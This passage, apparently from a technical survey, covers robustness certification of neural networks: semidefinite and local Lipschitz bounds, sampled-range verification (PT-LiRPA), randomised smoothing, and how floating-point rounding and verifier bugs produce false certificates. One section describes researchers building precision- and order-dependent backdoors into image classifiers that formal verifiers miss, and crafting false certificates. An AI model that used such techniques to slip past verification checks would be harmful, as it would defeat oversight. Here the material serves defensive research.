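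Shi and colleagues note that their method does not scale to networks with tens of convolutional layers on ImageNet. They also expect much looser results in the Euclidean norm, because bound propagation treats each neuron separately.

### Semidefinite bounds in the Euclidean norm

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds all neurons jointly and is designed for the Euclidean norm. It compares two network inputs. Let d be the resulting change in a neuron's input and p the change in its ReLU output. A ReLU's slope between any two points is between 0 and 1, so p lies between 0 and d, and p·(p − d) ≤ 0.

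LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and looks for the largest F for which

‖Δx‖² − F·‖Δy‖² + Σ λ·p·(p − d) ≥ 0

holds for all values of the changes, including combinations that no pair of inputs produces. Here Δx and Δy are the changes in the network's input and output. In the actual network, the sum is never positive, so ‖Δx‖² must be at least F·‖Δy‖². This proves L ≤ 1/√F. Semidefinite programming can find the best F and multipliers, because the condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix have no negative eigenvalues.

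This argument gives the exact answer on the running example, where f = (|z1| + |z2|)/2 and z1 and z2 are the inputs of the two neurons. Between any two points, let d1 and d2 be the changes in z1 and z2, and let s1 and s2 be the changes in their absolute values. The ReLU inequality is then equivalent to s² ≤ d² for each neuron, so

(Δf)² = (s1 + s2)²/4 ≤ (s1² + s2²)/2 ≤ (d1² + d2²)/2 = ‖Δx‖²

This proves L ≤ 1 in the Euclidean norm without any splitting. With two inputs, a step of max norm t has a Euclidean length of at most √2·t, so L in the max norm is at most 1.41. This is a tighter bound than the 2 from separate intervals. But the conversion factor is the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for an MNIST image.

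LipSDP uses the same slope limits everywhere, so its bound is global, and its cost rises steeply with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, adapt it to a ball and replace the large program with a sequence of small ones. Their method requires a fully connected network whose activation functions have known slope limits, and it handles one layer at a time:

1. Use the results from earlier layers to bound the Lipschitz constant of each neuron's input.
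2. Multiply this bound by the radius of the ball to get the largest possible distance from the neuron's value at the centre. This gives a range for the neuron's input.
3. Find the smallest and largest slopes of the activation function over that range. For a stable ReLU, the two are equal.
4. Solve a small semidefinite program for the layer's multipliers and pass a matrix summarising the result to the next layer.

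The number of small programs grows only linearly with depth. A faster version uses one multiplier per layer, and a third version replaces the programs with a formula.

The bounds become exact on small enough balls. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, random weights and leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.01 below zero. The layer product was 3.07 × 10^10, while the gradient norm at the centre, which is a lower bound on L, was 0.00154.

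| Radius of the ball | Most accurate version | Formula version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,804,000 | 20,620,000 |
| 1/5 | 84,710 | 11,970,000 |
| 1/25 | 0.00903 | 6,010,000 |
| 1/3,125 | 0.00154 | 600,800 |

At the smallest radius, the most accurate version matches the lower bound to the precision shown. Its bound falls by a factor of more than nine million as the radius shrinks from 1/5 to 1/25. The drop can be this sharp because looseness compounds from layer to layer, as in CROWN. The formula version stays loose because it widens every slope range to include zero, even for a neuron that is always active.

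Solving the layers one by one can also lose accuracy. On a random network with ten layers of ten neurons and a ball of radius 1, the most accurate version gave 4.62, while LipSDP's global bound was 2.05. On a network with 25 such layers, where local information mattered more, the bounds were 0.004 and 26.2 respectively.

The gain was smaller on a trained MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, whose training had penalised large gradients. Xu and Sivaranjani used the version with one multiplier per layer on 20 images and divided each margin by √2·L. For each image, they tried balls of eight sizes and kept the largest certified radius. These radii averaged 0.0122, which is 6.14 times the average from the layer product. A PGD attack with a radius of 0.5, about 40 times as large, caused errors on only 4.25% of test images, so most images are probably safe far beyond their certified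 radius.

### Training networks for tight bounds

Training can make a simple bound much more useful. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, tighten the layer product by deleting the rows and columns of neurons whose outputs are constant on the ball. They also cap each ReLU at a learned threshold, so that it is constant for large inputs as well as negative ones, and add a training penalty that encourages constant outputs. On CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean radius of 36/255, their ReLU network had a certified accuracy of 54.3%, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier Lipschitz method on the same architecture. Applying the new bound to the earlier network after training raised its certified accuracy only to 51.8%, so most of the gain came from training with the bound. Certified training lowered ordinary accuracy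 to 70.7%, compared with 87.5% for a network trained without certification.

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* instead replaces some unstable ReLUs with linear functions, which need no relaxation, and then continues adversarial training. It selects neurons with wide input ranges and large weights to the next layer. The paper states that a replacement with a slope of at most 1 cannot increase L, but the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is a counterexample. It equals x, so L = 1. Replacing the first ReLU with x gives x − ReLU(−x), which has slope 2 for negative x. The interval bound on L is 2 before and after the change, so the replacement closes the gap between the bound and L by making the network steeper.

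## Methods that combine sampling, search and bounds

Attacks can only disprove robustness, and a single pass of bound propagation can usually only prove it, so practical verifiers run both. Some newer methods also use random samples in the bound computation.

### Attack first, split last

Li and colleagues describe the order that α,β-CROWN usually follows:

1. PGD starts from a large batch of points in the ball and tries to make the margin negative. If it succeeds, the verifier returns the point it found and stops.
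2. If the attack fails, one pass of bound propagation computes a lower bound on the margin, without splitting any cases. If this bound is positive, the verifier returns "proved".
3. Otherwise, branch and bound begins, using the neuron ranges from step 2 as a starting point. The verifier also attacks the smaller pieces, where counterexamples may be easier to find. If time runs out, it returns "unknown".

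The running example, with a rival score of 3/4, shows each step at a different radius. At radius 0.8, one gradient step from the origin reaches (−0.8, 0), where f = 0.8 and the class changes. At radius 0.3, the attack fails and CROWN proves f ≤ 0.6, which is below 3/4 and so proves robustness. At radius 0.5, the attack fails again, but CROWN only proves f ≤ 1, so the verifier must split both neurons to lower the bound to 0.5.

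A counterexample disproves robustness on that ball but does not show how common such points are. "Proved" means that the property holds at every point in the ball, including those that no attack tried, but the result does not apply outside the ball. "Unknown" leaves robustness undecided. For example, at radius 0.5, a verifier that ran out of time after splitting one neuron would return "unknown" even though the property is true.

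### PT-LiRPA: sampled ranges inside a bound

In deep networks, CROWN's proved ranges for the hidden neurons are often far too wide. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, replace them with sampled ranges, which are usually too narrow, and attach a probability to the result. Their method, PT-LiRPA, works as follows:

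1. Draw n points uniformly from the ball (350,000 in most of the experiments) and run the network on all of them.
2. For each hidden neuron, sort the observed inputs to its activation function, Y1 ≤ Y2 ≤ ... ≤ Yn. The sampled range is [Y1, Yn].
3. Optionally, enlarge the range. The lower end moves down by (Y2 − Y1)/((1 − p)^(−a) − 1), where p is a chosen error probability and a is an estimate of how the values thin out towards the minimum. The upper end moves up in the same way.
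4. Draw CROWN's two lines for each neuron over this range, and substitute backward as usual.
5. If the result is inconclusive, split the problem and sample again in each piece.

If the sampled range of both sums in the running example is [−1.9, 1.9] instead of [−2, 2], the upper line becomes z/2 + 0.95 and the bound on f falls from 2 to 1.9. This line is invalid at the corner (1, 1), where the first sum is 2 and the line's height is only 1.95. The bound f ≤ 1.9 is still true because the second neuron's line is 0.95 too high at the same corner. Bounds from sampled ranges often hold in practice because of this kind of slack.

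### What the probability refers to

Marzari and colleagues prove one theorem for plain sampled ranges and state another for enlarged ones. The first concerns a ReLU network with m neurons, a confidence ψ and a share R, both between 0 and 1. If the method draws at least

ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

points separately for each neuron, then with probability at least ψ the computed linear function lies below f on at least a share R of the ball. The probability ψ is over the method's own random draws, and R is a share of the ball's volume. Neither describes the inputs that a user will meet.

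The formula divides both tolerances among the m neurons. Each neuron's range may fail on up to (1 − R)/m of the ball, and because different neurons can fail at different points, the total can reach 1 − R. Each range has confidence ψ^(1/m), so the product over all m ranges is ψ. For 2,048 neurons, R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99, the formula requires about 25 million points per neuron. The correct number is nearer 31 million, because the formula accounts for an error at only one end of each range. With 350,000 points, the formula supports only R = 0.93. The published algorithm also reuses one sample for all neurons, although the proof relies on separate samples. This is harmless, because adding up the failure probabilities gives almost the same sample size without requiring independence.

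Sampling the margin directly gives a statement of this strength with far less computation. If 4,603 random points in the ball all have a positive margin, we can conclude with 99% confidence that the class changes on at most 0.1% of the ball.

The second theorem concerns every point in the ball. It assumes that the extreme values of each neuron follow the same kind of limit distribution as in CLEVER. Each enlarged range then contains the neuron's value at every point with probability at least 1 − 2p. The probability that all m ranges are correct is at least 1 − 2mp, and if they are, the final linear bound holds throughout the ball.

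The guaranteed probability, 1 − 2mp, falls quickly as the number of neurons m grows. With p = 0.01, it reaches zero at 50 neurons. For 99% confidence in a network with 1,024 neurons, p must be at most about 0.000005, and a smaller p requires enlarging the ranges more. In a test on a digit classifier, PT-LiRPA's bounds became looser than alpha-CROWN's once 1 − p rose above 0.995. Alpha-CROWN's fully proved bound should therefore be better at 0.999995, the value needed for the whole network. This is hard to reconcile with the gains that Marzari and colleagues report at an overall confidence of at least 99%. Splitting lowers the guarantee further, because every piece needs its own correct ranges. With 100 pieces, the guarantee falls to 1 − 200mp.

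The enlargement formula also appears to contain an error. Suppose the share of the ball where the value is within t of the true minimum l is proportional to t^a. For large samples, the ratio (Y1 − l)/(Y2 − l), raised to the power a, is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so with probability 1 − p the true minimum is at most (Y2 − Y1)/((1 − p)^(−1/a) − 1) below Y1. The published formula has a in place of 1/a, which makes its actual confidence (1 − p)^(a²). For p = 0.01, this is 96% if a = 2 and 37% if a = 10. For a weighted sum of d inputs, a equals d.

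In Marzari and colleagues' worked example, a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons, some ranges are too narrow even after enlargement. One neuron computes 2x1 + x2, with x1 at most 2 and x2 at most 3, so it can reach 7, but its enlarged range ends at 6.99. Another can reach 20, but its range ends at 19.92. The final output bounds are still valid because CROWN's bounds are loose enough to cover the difference.

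### Reported gains, and why the output is not a certificate

The table shows the average max-norm radius that each method certified on ten images per network. PROVEN is an earlier method that derives probabilistic bounds from CROWN-style lines, and its figures come from the PROVEN paper. Each network's name gives its number of layers and neurons per layer.

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | CROWN with PT-LiRPA |
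|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0047 |

PT-LiRPA's radii are up to 3.6 times as large as CROWN's. When combined with alpha-CROWN, beta-CROWN or a later variant, PT-LiRPA still increased the radius by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 on three MNIST networks. Sampling took less than half a second in total for each network. But a larger radius is an improvement only if it is correct, and the comparison includes no attack distances, which could be used to detect a radius that is too large.

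In one experiment, an exact solver computed the exact range of each of the ten outputs for one image and the first network in the table. The exact range of the first output was [−17.26, −15.49]. Alpha-CROWN gave [−17.77, −15.20], and adding PT-LiRPA narrowed this to [−17.44, −15.38]. For all ten outputs, the PT-LiRPA range contained the exact range.

Marzari and colleagues also added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and ran it on tasks from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions. On 72 tasks that distort the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, the number of unknown answers fell from two to zero and the total time from 1,554 to 409 seconds. On 24 TinyImageNet tasks, the unknowns fell from six to zero and the time from 1,430 to 426 seconds. All eight former unknowns became "robust", but the sound verifier had timed out on them, so it could not confirm the new answers. On two easier sets the answers did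 not change, and PT-LiRPA saved time on only one of them.

The earlier sum of 784 inputs shows how such an answer can be wrong. Let f(x) = ReLU(x1 + ... + x784 − 10) on the same ball of radius 0.1, where the sum can reach 78.4 but the largest of 350,000 random values is typically about 7.5. The neuron appears to be always inactive, so the method returns f = 0 on the whole ball, although the true maximum of f is 68.4. Enlarging the range by the published formula with p = 0.01 typically raises the estimated maximum of the sum to about 18, which is still far too low. CROWN computes this range exactly because the neuron is in the first layer, but the same cancellation can affect neurons in deeper layers, where exact ranges take a lot of computation.

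When PT-LiRPA replaces the sound bounds in the pipeline, "proved" becomes a statistical claim that depends on the assumption about extreme values. A counterexample from PGD is still as conclusive as before. Sampling can also help without losing soundness if it only guides choices where every option gives a valid bound. For example, a verifier can use samples to choose slopes for alpha-CROWN's lower lines and still compute the bound from proved ranges.

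### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for every point within a radius, but for a different classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input number and returns the class that the original network is most likely to assign to the noisy copy. Let p1 be the probability of that class and p2 the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within the Euclidean radius

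R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Since p2 is at most 1 − p1, the simpler expression σ·Φ⁻¹(p1) is also a safe radius.

The simpler formula follows from a bound on how far p1 can fall when the input moves. Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. Of all the sets of inputs with probability p1, the one that loses the most probability is a half-space that the cloud moves directly away from. Its probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p1) − r/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p1).

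Nobody can compute p1 exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. A first batch of noisy copies selects the class, and a second batch gives a lower confidence bound on p1. If all n copies in the second batch receive the selected class, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Noisy copies, all with the same class | Lower bound on p1 | Certified radius |
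|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

A radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million copies, even if they all agreed. If only 90% of 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.89 and the radius is about 0.61.

The radius applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. For example, a network with one input that predicts a different class only between 0.001 and 0.002 has a minimum adversarial distortion of 0.001 at x0 = 0. With σ = 0.5, the noise moves the input into that interval with a probability of about 0.0008, so p1 is 0.9992 and the smoothed classifier has a safe radius of 1.58. To benefit from the guarantee, one has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which evaluates the network many times for each prediction.

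This also limits Marzari and colleagues' comparison of PT-LiRPA with smoothing. PT-LiRPA's radius was larger on six of seven networks, by a factor of up to 2.26, and smaller on the deepest CIFAR-10 network (0.0047 against 0.0063). However, the two radii describe different classifiers, and the formula above uses Euclidean distance, whereas PT-LiRPA's radii are in the max norm.

### Joining smoothing to Lipschitz bounds

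The formula with p2 can certify a radius even if no class has a majority. With σ = 0.5, p1 = 0.45 and p2 = 0.10, it gives a radius of 0.29, while the simpler formula certifies no radius. But it requires confidence bounds for several classes at once. The standard correction divides the allowed error by the number of classes, so an error of 0.001 becomes one in a million for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) show by a counterexample that the error can't be divided by two just because only two probabilities appear in the formula. They instead use a first batch of samples to merge the unlikely classes into one group. If three groups remain, they divide the error by three instead of 1,000.

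They also derive a radius that uses the network's Lipschitz constant. It benefits from combining two limits on how fast the smoothed probability p can fall. The noise limits the slope of p to φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. This limit is strict when p is near 1 and loose when p is near 1/2. If the original network's class probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most K everywhere, then so does p, its average over the noise, so K also limits the slope.

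Suppose σ = 0.5, K = 0.4 and p = 0.99. The noise alone gives a radius of 1.16, and the Lipschitz constant alone gives (0.99 − 0.5)/0.4 = 1.23. Each limits how fast p can fall with distance, and applying the stricter limit at each value of p gives a radius of 1.53. The noise limit is stricter as p falls from 0.99 to 0.88, and the Lipschitz limit is stricter from 0.88 to 0.5.

Delattre and colleagues report that their approach narrows the gap between certified and observed robustness. They argue that the Lipschitz assumption is reasonable because networks trained with noise tend to have small local constants. However, a certificate requires a proof that the constant is valid.

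With a proved global Lipschitz constant, a deterministic certificate takes one evaluation of the network, compared with 100,000 in the last row of the table. But a constant small enough to be useful usually requires special training, whereas smoothing works with any architecture.

### From sampled images to the data distribution

All the methods so far examine one input at a time. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, study what can be inferred about unchecked images from many local checks. Their procedure draws images from the data distribution and records, for each image, the network's confidence in its prediction and a robustness radius from a local check, which can be an attack or a verifier.

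Choose tolerances ε, δ and p_min. If the sample is large enough, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every radius ρ and every confidence level κ up to a cut-off. If no sampled image with confidence of at least κ has a radius below ρ, then

Pr( radius < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ ) < ε/p_min

The cut-off ensures that the network's confidence exceeds κ on at least a fraction p_min of all images. Without it, the statement could concern a group of images so rare that the sample contains hardly any.

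The required sample size does not depend on the network or the number of inputs, because the theorem uses only the two recorded numbers. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = p_min = 0.01, it is 989,534 images, and the resulting bound on the probability is 1%. Checking a single pair of ρ and κ chosen in advance would need only about 46,000 images for the same ε and δ. With the larger sample, the result holds for all pairs at once, so the user can read off a radius for any confidence level afterwards.

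The meaning of the statement depends on the local check. If the check is an attack, it means only that this attack would break fewer than 1% of confident images within ρ, and a better attack might break many more. A sound verifier never returns a radius that is too large, so with a verifier the theorem does limit the share of images that have a counterexample within ρ, although ρ may be far too small.

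The running times also differ. For the verifier, Blohm and colleagues relaxed the tolerances to ε = 0.0025 and p_min = 0.05, which reduces the sample to 31,635 images but raises the bound on the probability to 5%. Checking a convolutional network with 1.7 million parameters this way took about four hours. Checking an adversarially trained network with 9.5 million parameters, using PGD and the full 989,534 images, took about five hours.

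Tests of the predictions on unseen images used 40 networks, and 211 of the 230 runs were consistent with the theorem. In the worst runs with PGD, about 1.7% of the confident test images fell below the predicted radius, compared with the permitted 1%. The test images went through the same local check as the sample, so the experiment measures how well the recorded radii carry over to new images. It can't reveal counterexamples that PGD missed in both sets.

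The sampling also departed from the theorem's assumptions. For each network, Blohm and colleagues had 10,000 to 12,000 held-out images, so they added Gaussian noise to make 80 to 100 versions of each, almost a million samples in total. Strictly, the guarantee applies to this noisy distribution. They prove that if no event's probability differs by more than Λ between the sampled and real distributions, the bound becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With the tolerances used for PGD, this bound reaches 100% at Λ ≈ 0.005, so even a slight mismatch removes the formal guarantee, although most runs were still consistent with it.

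## Whether a certificate holds for the network as it runs

The soundness proof for CROWN assumes exact real-number arithmetic, as do the proofs behind most other certificates. A deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring representable numbers depends on their size. Just below 1, the gap is 2^−24 (about 0.00000006), and just above 2^24, or 16,777,216, it is 2.

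Because every step rounds, the order of addition can change a sum. In the running example, the exact output at x1 = 1, x2 = 3·2^−26 is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, x1 + x2 rounds to 1 and x1 − x2 rounds to 1 − 2^−24. Adding these two numbers gives 2 after rounding, and subtracting x1 leaves 1. Subtracting x1 from the first number before adding the second gives 1 − 2^−24. If the other class has the constant score 1 − 2^−24, the first order predicts the class with score f, and the second produces a tie. Software usually resolves a tie in favor of the class listed first, so the same weights and input can give two different classes.

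Large intermediate numbers make the effect much bigger. The exact value of 2^24 + 1 + 1 − 2^24 − 1 is 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding from left to right gives −1, because both of the added ones are lost to rounding. Adding the two ones together first gives the correct answer. If this sum is a margin, the predicted class depends on the order of addition.

A certificate can fail for three separate reasons:

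- The verifier rounds. If the exact lower bound on a margin is slightly negative, the computed bound may come out positive.
- The deployed network rounds. Even a verifier that calculates exactly proves a statement about a network that nobody runs.
- The verifier has a bug. The resulting error can be of any size, and more precise arithmetic does not remove it.

### Exploiting the rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that solves mixed-integer programs in 64-bit arithmetic. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and looked for false certificates in three steps:

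1. Darken an image until the verifier only just declares it robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the ball with the smallest margin, which is now close to zero.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of pixels, keeping those that lower the margin, until the real software predicts another class.

They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five PyTorch implementations of convolution and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes. The first step moves each image to the edge of what the verifier accepts, so the success rate does not estimate how often ordinary certificates fail.

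CROWN's loose bounds gave it some protection. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. However, Jia and Rinard built a network on which CROWN gave a wrong result. They set one neuron's bias so that its largest input in the ball was zero in exact arithmetic. CROWN therefore treated the neuron as always inactive, but rounding activated it in all five implementations and changed the class.

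Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, for the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, for the deployed program. A verifier can round every interval outward and still lack practical soundness. For example, if it adds 1 + 1 + 2^24 in that order in single precision, no step needs rounding, so its interval contains only 2^24 + 2. A program that starts with 2^24 and adds the ones separately gets 2^24, which is outside the interval.

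They used such sums to build backdoors into an MNIST classifier. A few extra neurons detect the precision or the order of addition and make the network give wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 0.11% on a graphics processor when PyTorch handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten at a time, because the batch size changed the order of addition.

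Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, including versions of DeepPoly and beta-CROWN. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three order-based backdoors, although the latter stayed inactive in all eight software and hardware settings they tried. All ten detected the easiest order-based backdoor, in which ordinary interval arithmetic already covers the harmful output.

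### The risk for networks without a backdoor

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured the risk on networks that nobody had manipulated. The certifier, from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025), calculates with exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. On three image classifiers with Euclidean radii between 0.141 and 0.3, PGD found no 8-bit image that refuted a certificate. Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.

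Murray then added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and corrected for it in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic and leave the Lipschitz bounds unchanged, but they make the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. PGD found counterexamples to 24 of these certificates. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10. Rounding is a minor concern for users who train their own network, at least at these radii, but a serious one for weights from an untrusted source.

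### Bugs in verifiers

Finding bugs in a verifier requires problems with known answers that it cannot settle by a quick attack. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else in the ball. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that both AutoAttack and PGD, run with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, failed to find.

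Any verifier that reports one of these cases as proved is wrong. On two networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values, α,β-CROWN "proved" all ten false properties when it split neurons. NeuralSAT, another verifier, made the same ten errors. Both used a library that assumed pooling windows never overlap, a bug its developers have since fixed. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, "proved" 29 of 30 false properties on one tanh network and two vision transformers, and the cause remains unknown. No verifier "proved" a false property on the fully connected networks or on the ReLU convolutional networks without pooling. This is limited evidence that the verifiers are correct on those networks, since a verifier that times out also avoids such errors.

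The annual verification competition also records wrong answers. The table shows how many there were in the competition's regular track, including reports of a violation without a valid counterexample. A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
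| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |

Kaulen and colleagues explain that the 2025 organisers reported two counts because the same counterexample sometimes gave different outputs on different hardware. When the organisers allowed a small tolerance, they accepted more counterexamples, which contradicted more proofs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter rule in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A counterexample's input must lie exactly in the allowed region, and the organisers compute the network's output for it in one fixed software environment. A counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that reported a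 proof.

The counts mix different kinds of failure. SobolBox's proofs are unsound by design because they rely on sampled and optimised outputs. Agate's developer attributes part of the tool's poor result to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The counts can also miss errors, because a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. One set of competition tasks avoids this problem by using networks that encode 100 logical formulas with known answers, and another set comes from SoundnessBench.

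### Remedies and their costs

Outward rounding moves every computed lower bound down to the next representable number and every upper bound up. This keeps the verifier's own rounding errors from invalidating the bounds, but makes the bounds slightly wider. The bounds also hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations as the network. Reproducible operators fix this order, but *TAO* (2025) notes that they sacrifice some performance and take considerable engineering work.

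Another option is a safety margin, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject such fixed allowances because a network's weights can magnify rounding errors without limit. Murray instead calculates the allowance for each input. For every rival class, the certificate requires

m̂(x0) − L·ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0

where m̂(x0) is the margin that the deployed network computes, L is an upper bound on the exact margin's Lipschitz constant, and the two E terms bound the rounding error at x0 and anywhere in the ball. Both are necessary because the proof goes from the computed margin at x0 to the exact one, uses L to reach another point, and then returns to the computed margin there. The error bounds hold for every order of adding up a weighted sum, so changing the batch size cannot invalidate them. They do not cover methods such as Winograd convolution, which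 replace the weighted sum with a different calculation.

The next table shows the share of test inputs that the method certifies in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, the method also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic to tighten the error bounds.

| Dataset | Ignoring the network's rounding | With error bounds | With tightened error bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
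| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because the error bounds grow with the length of the input vector, which on that dataset is about 200 times the radius. A network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on a dataset of handwritten characters. The method rejected every false certificate from Murray's earlier experiments, but it certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

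Jia and Rinard also suggest quantised networks, whose weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the numerical error. But researchers know less about training and verifying such networks.

One could also verify the network's program code, including its arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of them and a wrong answer for 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

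Checkable proofs guard against bugs in the verifier. The verifier writes down a justification for every case, and a much smaller program checks it, so the user has to trust only the checker. Zhou and colleagues note that the existing systems each work with one particular verifier. Ladner and colleagues still consider requiring proofs from all competitors a long-term goal. A correct proof about exact arithmetic also doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network.

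The most thorough protection against bugs is to prove the certifier's code correct. Tobler and colleagues did this in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, for a method based on Lipschitz bounds. They had found three flaws in an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues. To exploit one, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an MNIST network and doubled those in the next, which leaves the predictions essentially unchanged. The faulty program then computed Lipschitz constants that were far too small. It reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

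The verified certifier was slow because it used exact fractions, taking tens of hours to bound the layer norms of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray cut this to 19.5 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and tracking its rounding error. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind this faster version, but not the Python program that implements it. For bound propagation, *TorchLean* (2026) includes a machine-checked soundness proof of interval propagation and basic versions of CROWN's passes. The full alpha- and beta-CROWN search is still in progress, and the link to the floating-point arithmetic of real hardware is still assumed.

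### Checking a counterexample and checking a certificate

One can check an attack's counterexample by running the deployed network on it. This requires no model of rounding, but the run must use the deployed software and hardware, since the result may differ elsewhere. Random sampling has the same advantage when it estimates V, because every observed output change occurred in the deployed program. A certificate from bound propagation covers inputs that nobody has run, so it needs a model of how the deployed network rounds on all of them.

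Rounding can dominate a sampled slope when the two points are very close. The SoftSign activation, x/(|x| + 1), rises everywhere in exact arithmetic, but Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. The sampled slope has a magnitude of about 0.021, while the true slope there is 1/256, or about 0.004. The sampled magnitude is therefore not a valid lower bound on the exact function's L in a small ball around 15.

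### The limits set by the ball and the norm

Even a certificate that accounts for all rounding covers only the ball and norm it was computed for. Converting it to another norm can shrink its radius considerably. The max norm never exceeds the Euclidean norm, so a max-norm certificate also covers the Euclidean ball of the same radius. But a Euclidean radius of 0.3 on a 784-pixel image guarantees only a max-norm radius of 0.3/28, or about 0.011. This covers changing every pixel by two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, but not by three.

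Many harmless changes lie outside both balls. Moving a white digit one pixel sideways turns some black pixels white, which is a max-norm distance of 1, ten times the radius that Jia and Rinard used for MNIST. A competition benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues covers camera movements by giving each pixel the full range of values it takes during the movement. The resulting box contains every view from the moving camera, but also many images that no camera position would produce, so a counterexample may not correspond to any real movement. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

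## The methods compared on the same networks and inputs

Two estimates can be compared fairly only if they measure the same quantity for the same network, input and perturbation ball, with distance in the same norm. A mismatch in any of these can matter more than the choice of method. Running time matters too, because most methods improve with more time. Sampling can draw more points, attacks can restart more often and verifiers can split more cases. According to Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 edition of the annual verification competition, teams choose between rented machines of equal cost, and each case has a time limit, which the organisers adjust for each tool's start-up time.

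### Two functions with known answers

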